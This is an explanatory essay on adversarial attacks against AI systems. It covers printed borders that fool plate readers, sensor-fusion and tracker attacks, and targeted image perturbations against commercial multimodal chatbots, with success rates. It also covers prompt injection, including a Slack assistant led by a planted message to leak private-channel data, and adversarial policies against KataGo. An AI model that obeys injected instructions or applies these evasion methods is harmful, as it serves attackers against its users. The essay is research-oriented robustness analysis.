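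The effort needed for a more sophisticated attack is also falling. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tried to fool a licence-plate reader for under $100, with all the code written by commercial AI assistants. They took 300 photographs of one car in various places and lighting, and used 240 to optimise a printed border that sits behind the plate without covering any of it. Printing the border cost about $50. The program fitted the border to the plate's perspective in each photograph, darkened it at random, and penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which print badly. The AI assistants suggested both the perspective fitting and the penalty.

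In the best conditions, the border cut the rate of correct readings by 60%. It made the software report a chosen false number 18% of the time, though that number differed from the real one by only two characters. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that the border is legal in Texas, so the police might have little power to stop people using it.

The attackers targeted an open-source license plate reader whose weights anyone can download, and they designed the border for one car and one plate. AI assistants have made the programming easier, but they don't give an attacker the weights of a closed system. For an attacker without those weights, the rooftop tests are still the better guide to whether an attack will work.

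### Demonstrations and crimes

Actual cases could help settle the dispute. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It distinguishes exercises by researchers from incidents in the wild. The table lists three of the exercises and two of the incidents.

| Case | Type | How the input got past the system | Computed with a model? |
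|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware detector, 2019 | exercise | Researchers appended text from a video game to malicious files | no |
| Proofpoint email filter, 2019 | exercise | Researchers trained a copy of the filter on scores it left in email headers, then chose words that improved the score | yes |
| Commercial face identification service | exercise | MITRE's own team used a printed pattern optimised on other models | yes |
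| Shanghai tax system, from 2018 | crime | Two people turned stolen photographs into moving faces and fed them in through a modified phone | no |
| California unemployment benefits, 2020–21 | crime | A man used stolen identities and false licences with photographs of himself in wigs | no |

The Cylance trick worked on almost 90% of 384 malicious files, and an attacker could have reused it without knowing any mathematics. The pair in the Shanghai case issued false invoices worth about $77 million, and the man in the California case filed at least 180 false claims and received at least $3.4 million. Both frauds defeated a face-matching system by altering its input, and neither required an input gradient.

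This pattern supports Apruzzese and colleagues. Image perturbations have been public knowledge since 2013, and free software can compute them, yet no well-known criminal case has depended on one. But the record is biased, because police and reporters notice a fraud when money disappears, while a file that a filter wrongly passes leaves little trace, and companies have few reasons to publish their failures. The absence of cases is therefore fairly good evidence that attacks on road signs are rare, since a successful one would cause visible accidents, but much weaker evidence that attacks on content filters and malware detectors are.

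### Safeguards around the model

A wrong output does harm only if the rest of the system fails to catch it. Engineers often use a second sensor to catch the first one's mistakes, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, alongside a camera. The second sensor helps if the attack doesn't affect it. A sticker on a stop sign changes the sign's colour but hardly changes its shape, so lidar still detects a flat object on a post, though it can't read the word on it.

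Cao and colleagues tested this protection in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). They optimised the shape of an object such as a traffic cone, because shape affects both sensors, and hid it from the combined system in more than 90% of trials. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's driving software hit the object every time. The attack required full knowledge of the networks, and a simulated crash is weaker evidence than a real one. But it shows that one object can defeat both sensors at once, so the second sensor is not a fully independent check on the first.

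Twin cameras are even less independent, since both record the same stripes. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole object with a computed texture that blends its apparent depth into the background. In tests on a complete set of driving software, the attack led to missed obstacles and faulty route planning. Rampazzi's team has built defences against repeated patterns. It added a check to traditional software that recognises these patterns and stops the system from choosing the wrong match, and it modified the AI models to respond differently to them. It tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle. An adaptive attack by outsiders would be a harder test, and many earlier defences failed against such attacks.

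Tracking objects over time protects well against attacks that ignore the tracker, but like the memory for road signs, it can help an attacker who takes it into account. A tracker follows each object from frame to frame and keeps following it if one detection fails. Jia and colleagues found in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (2020) that an attack which only hides an object has to succeed in more than 98% of frames to affect a typical tracker. They then designed an attack on the tracker itself, which moves the detected box slightly in the wrong direction so that the tracker records a false speed and loses the real object. This attack succeeded almost every time after altering an average of three frames, while the ordinary attack succeeded at most 25% of the time.

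Human review is the most effective safeguard, because a person looking at a small perturbation nearly always gives the right answer. A shirt designed to defeat recognition software doesn't hide anyone from a guard who watches the footage. But nobody can watch every camera, so guards usually check only the clips that the software flags, and if the shirt prevents the alert, nobody looks. Similarly, a medical system that refers only low-confidence images to a doctor won't refer an altered image that it misclassifies with high confidence. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged cases would catch some of these attacks and give an estimate of how many get through, but a 1% sample would still miss 99 out of 100 on average.

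## Attacks on models that write and act

Road-sign readers, face matchers and malware detectors all choose from a fixed list of answers. Many newer systems write a reply or carry out a task instead. If someone uploads a photograph to a chatbot and asks what it shows, "a dog on a beach" and "a spaniel running across wet sand" may both be right. The formal definitions of an adversarial example compare the model's label with a true label, but a question like this has no single true label.

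NIST's definition of an integrity violation does not depend on labels. It requires a system to misperform against its intended objectives in a way that serves the attacker. Three tests cover most of what "misperform" can mean for a reply or an action:

- the output describes the input falsely
- the output is a text that the attacker chose
- the system takes an action that the user did not ask for

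### Trying the tests

Suppose an attacker alters the photograph of the dog and the chatbot describes a child eating cake. People can see at once that the description is false, even though they could never list every true description. But chatbots also make mistakes on unaltered photographs, so the tester has to compare replies to the altered and unaltered versions over several runs, because the wording changes each time. Checking for false statements also misses omissions, such as a caption that mentions the street but not the pedestrian, because everything in the caption is true.

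In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an OpenAI study, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) give an example of an attack meant to make a model output a specific text. They gave a model a factual question and a web page that contained the answer, then added instructions to the page telling the model to output the word "COMPROMISED". That word doesn't belong in the answer, so success is easy to score. In other cases the attacker's chosen text may be appropriate or even true. A faithful summary of the same page might mention the word, and a hotel that plants an instruction to recommend it may really be the best in town. The test is whether the model would have given the same answer without the alteration.

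As an example of unrequested actions, Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor. An attacker could post instructions in a public channel of the workplace chat service Slack and get its AI assistant to reveal confidential data from private channels. This was a breach of confidentiality, but it happened because the assistant served the attacker instead of the user. An agent asked to book a train will open pages and fill in forms that nobody mentioned, so the test is whether an action serves the request. When the request is vague, people may disagree about that.

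### From pixels to sentences

A model that answers questions about pictures usually has three parts, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that summarise its content. A small connecting network converts these lists into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then writes the reply.

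An attacker can leave the language model alone and aim at the encoder. Let x be the picture to alter, x_t a picture of what the model should report, and E₁, …, E_M some encoders that the attacker has downloaded. The attack solves

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: the average over i of cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(x_t))

where cos is the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction). If the attack works, the altered dog looks like a dog to a person, but its encoding resembles that of the cake picture. The language model then accurately describes the encoding it received. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an attack of this kind that never has to compute gradients through the much larger language model.

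The encoders are often versions of CLIP, which is easy to steer because it is confident across enormous regions of its input space. Training a good encoder is expensive, so many developers start from a published one. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the BLIP-2 models on the main public download site share a single image encoder. A perturbation that fools a shared encoder has a good chance of misleading every product built on it.

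Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their encoders secret, so an attacker has to rely on transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the weaker results on commercial models to a larger gap between them and the attacker's surrogates. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that attacks transfer better between related models. The team attacked six open models, first with three encoders and then with a stronger set of five that included one from the InternVL family. The success rate rose by 13.8 percentage points on the InternVL model and by 8.7 to 11.5 points on the others. The larger set differed in other ways too, so the family relationship may explain only part of the extra gain on the InternVL model.

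### Results on commercial models

Until 2025 these attacks mostly failed on commercial models, which often described the altered pictures as "blurry" or "abstract". *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the worst transfer. Its method, M-Attack, runs for 300 steps. Before each step it takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered picture, enlarges it, and matches it to the target. The perturbation must therefore contain recognisable detail in every region.

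Zhao and colleagues noticed that the gradients from two overlapping crops were almost at right angles, so successive steps hardly reinforced one another. Vision transformers cut a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch. The second version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from ten crops at each step and also uses pictures similar to the target to guide the attack.

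In both studies, each pixel value could change by up to 16 levels out of 255. The commercial model captioned the altered picture and the target picture, and a second language model rated the similarity of the captions from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the rating exceeded 0.3.

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7, with reasoning | 35% | 67% |
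| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |

With two more surrogates, M-Attack-V2 reached 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The attackers had no access to either model's weights and didn't query either model while computing the perturbations. The attacks were also targeted, which makes these results more worrying than those from earlier transfer tests on ImageNet networks, where any wrong label counted.

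A rating of 0.3 is a low threshold, however. On the scale that Shahgir and colleagues gave their own judge, 0.3 to 0.5 means that two captions share a theme but are not highly similar. Zhao and colleagues also checked the replies against keywords that people had assigned to each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". On GPT-6 Astra, 50% of the replies matched at least half the keywords and 20% matched all of them. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 88% and 48%. So the attacker can often control the general content of the model's reply, but less often the details. The main tests used only 100 pairs of pictures, so a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

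Shahgir and colleagues used 1,000 pairs and required a rating of at least 0.5. They ran the attack of Wang, Ma and colleagues, which also matches the encoders' intermediate layers and starts from a coarse version of the target. The attack succeeded on 32% of pictures with GPT-6.1 Sol, 46% with Gemini 4 Argon and 69% with Claude Opus 5.5. Starting from a trained network's perturbation instead of random noise raised these rates to 37%, 51% and 72%. On the six open models, replacing the judge with a more lenient language model raised the average success rate from 73% to 82% for the same replies.

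Smaller perturbations are much less effective. When Zhao and colleagues cut the budget to 8 levels, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of pictures with the GPT-6 models, and at 4 levels no attack exceeded 20%. At 8 levels, 98% of the pictures still fooled Grok 4.7. An attacker who needs an invisible change therefore has a fair chance against some current products and a poor one against others.

Attacks are also starting to need less computation to run in bulk. The network that Shahgir and colleagues trained produces a perturbation in four passes, using roughly 1/150 of the computation of the usual search. Used alone, it succeeded on 53% of pictures across the six open models. Training it took as much computation as about 230,000 ordinary attacks with three encoders, so it saves computation overall only for someone who wants to alter pictures on a very large scale. That might be a website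 owner trying to stop AI agents from harvesting images, a use Shahgir and colleagues suggest.

### Instructions in place of noise

The web page that told a model to output "COMPROMISED" is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. As with a perturbed image, the system can end up doing what the attacker wants. The injected page also fits the definition of an adversarial example, because Zaremba and colleagues only added text to it and left the correct answer to the user's question in place.

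A perturbed image misleads a language model about what the picture contains, whereas in prompt injection the model reads a web page correctly but treats part of it as a command. The model receives the user's request and the page as one sequence of text. Zaremba and colleagues list the ability to separate instructions from data as a precondition for safe behaviour.

Writing an instruction requires no gradients, surrogate model or mathematics, so prompt injection suits the kind of attacker who blurs a logo on a phishing page. A person inspecting a web page can find an injected instruction, and software can search for suspicious phrases, but neither check finds a faint pattern in a photograph. Training a network to withstand pixel changes of 8 grey levels does not protect it against a readable instruction, so an agent that browses the web needs defences against both kinds of attack.

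Researchers also use both methods to make models comply with requests that their developers trained them to refuse.

### Superhuman Go programs

The best programs for the board game Go have been far stronger than any human for years, which makes them a hard test of whether these weaknesses disappear as models become more capable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. Their attacker uses only legal moves to steer the game into positions that KataGo misjudges, rather than altering an existing input.

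Researchers trained an attacker against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, with the attacker learning only from its own moves. While planning, it could run KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the weights. The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. After the researchers blocked that method, a second attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

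The attacker plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs, who easily recognize its strategy. Human experts have also learned the ring trick and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether defences could fix the problem. Go should be a favourable case, as an attacker has few possible moves each turn and a defender knows exactly which trick to guard against. Playing well under attack also doesn't conflict with playing well in general. They examined three defences:

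- KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training games.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the design was at fault.

The first two defences worked well against the attackers KataGo had trained on, but new attackers beat them. The table shows how often the new attackers won and how many steps KataGo searched before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 steps.

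| KataGo version | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | a new trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on both | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | long ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

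The newly trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. The transformer version also lost to ring attacks, so convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against an equal that plays the same way may never learn to judge such rings properly.

Defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched further ahead. But the defended program seems to have learned to recognise only particular versions of the ring attack, whereas a person who has seen one version can recognise others.

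### More time to reason

Searching ahead in Go resembles the way reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether more reasoning protects language models from attacks. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini no extra training against attacks and varied only how much the models reasoned.

In one experiment, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked stretch of text that an attacker could fill. The attacker tried to make them output the correct answer plus one, seven times the correct answer, or the number 42. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for attacks of a given length, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Sometimes it rose first, probably because a model needs some reasoning to follow an attacker's more complicated request. Results were similar for the injected web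 pages, where models given enough reasoning almost never output "COMPROMISED".

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker, which had more success. It had access to the model's weights and could insert arbitrary lists of numbers where the model expects words, using gradients to optimise them. Longer reasoning still helped the model resist, but with enough of these inserts the attack worked at every level of reasoning tested.

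Their image tests are weaker evidence. A version of o1 that accepts pictures classified photographs that other researchers had perturbed in 2023 to fool Google's Bard chatbot. Its accuracy rose with more reasoning, but so did its accuracy on the unaltered photographs. More importantly, nobody had adapted the perturbations to o1, so the experiment measured resistance to an old attack. Earlier defences of image classifiers often passed such tests before an adaptive attack broke them.

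Two months later, Li and colleagues reported that M-Attack succeeded on 94% of pictures with o1, about the same as with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers. They suggest that the two models have similar vision components and that o1 reasons only in text. OpenAI's o3 can also reason about images, but Zhao and colleagues still fooled it 98% of the time. Some of o3's replies mentioned suspicious marks in the picture and then described the attacker's target anyway.

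*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when an attacked input is closer to the model's training data, which would explain both sets of results. Reasoning should therefore help most in models that are already robust, for instance through adversarial training, and should help less robust models only when the perturbation is small. Experiments, including white-box attacks on images, matched these predictions.

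Longer reasoning can also create a new weakness. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed the benefit for smaller open models, but found that it reverses when an attacker can see the intermediate steps. Longer reasoning is more likely to include something the attacker wants. Hiding the steps may not be enough, because some models call outside tools while they reason, and attackers have ways to extract hidden reasoning.

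### Does capability bring robustness?

The best case for optimism concerns prompt injection, because deciding whether a sentence on a web page is a command from the user is a matter of judgement, which better reasoning should improve. Zaremba and colleagues found this improvement without preparing the models for any particular attack, and the same reasoning makes the models better at ordinary tasks. Adversarial training, by contrast, usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and covers only the changes its designers thought of. OpenAI's newer models also resist perturbed images better than its older ones. The original M-Attack fooled GPT-4o on 95% of pictures and GPT-6 Astra on 40%.

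Anthropic's models, by contrast, became easier to fool. M-Attack fooled Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 29% of pictures in one study and the far more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 85% in another. The studies used different judges, but that can hardly explain a 56-point gap. Success rates also differed by a factor of two among the current models that Shahgir and colleagues tested, so something other than general ability must matter a great deal. The choice of image encoder is an obvious candidate, but the companies don't publish the details needed to check.

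Go provides the clearest evidence that greater capability does not guarantee robustness. KataGo was superhuman, could search millions of steps ahead and had trained specifically against the ring attack, but still lost to new versions of it. Search relies on the network's evaluation of each position, so if the network evaluates rings incorrectly, searching further ahead may only partly correct the error. A language model that reasons about a corrupted image encoding has a similar problem. Larger classifiers became more robust when developers also used adversarial training, but Zaremba and colleagues note that scale alone brought little improvement.

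Reasoning may protect current models better than these tests show, because Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models at low reasoning effort and Shahgir and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could. A model that reasons for longer might detect that a picture is suspicious and, unlike o3, act on that suspicion by zooming in or requesting another photograph. An attacker could then optimise the perturbation against those checks too.
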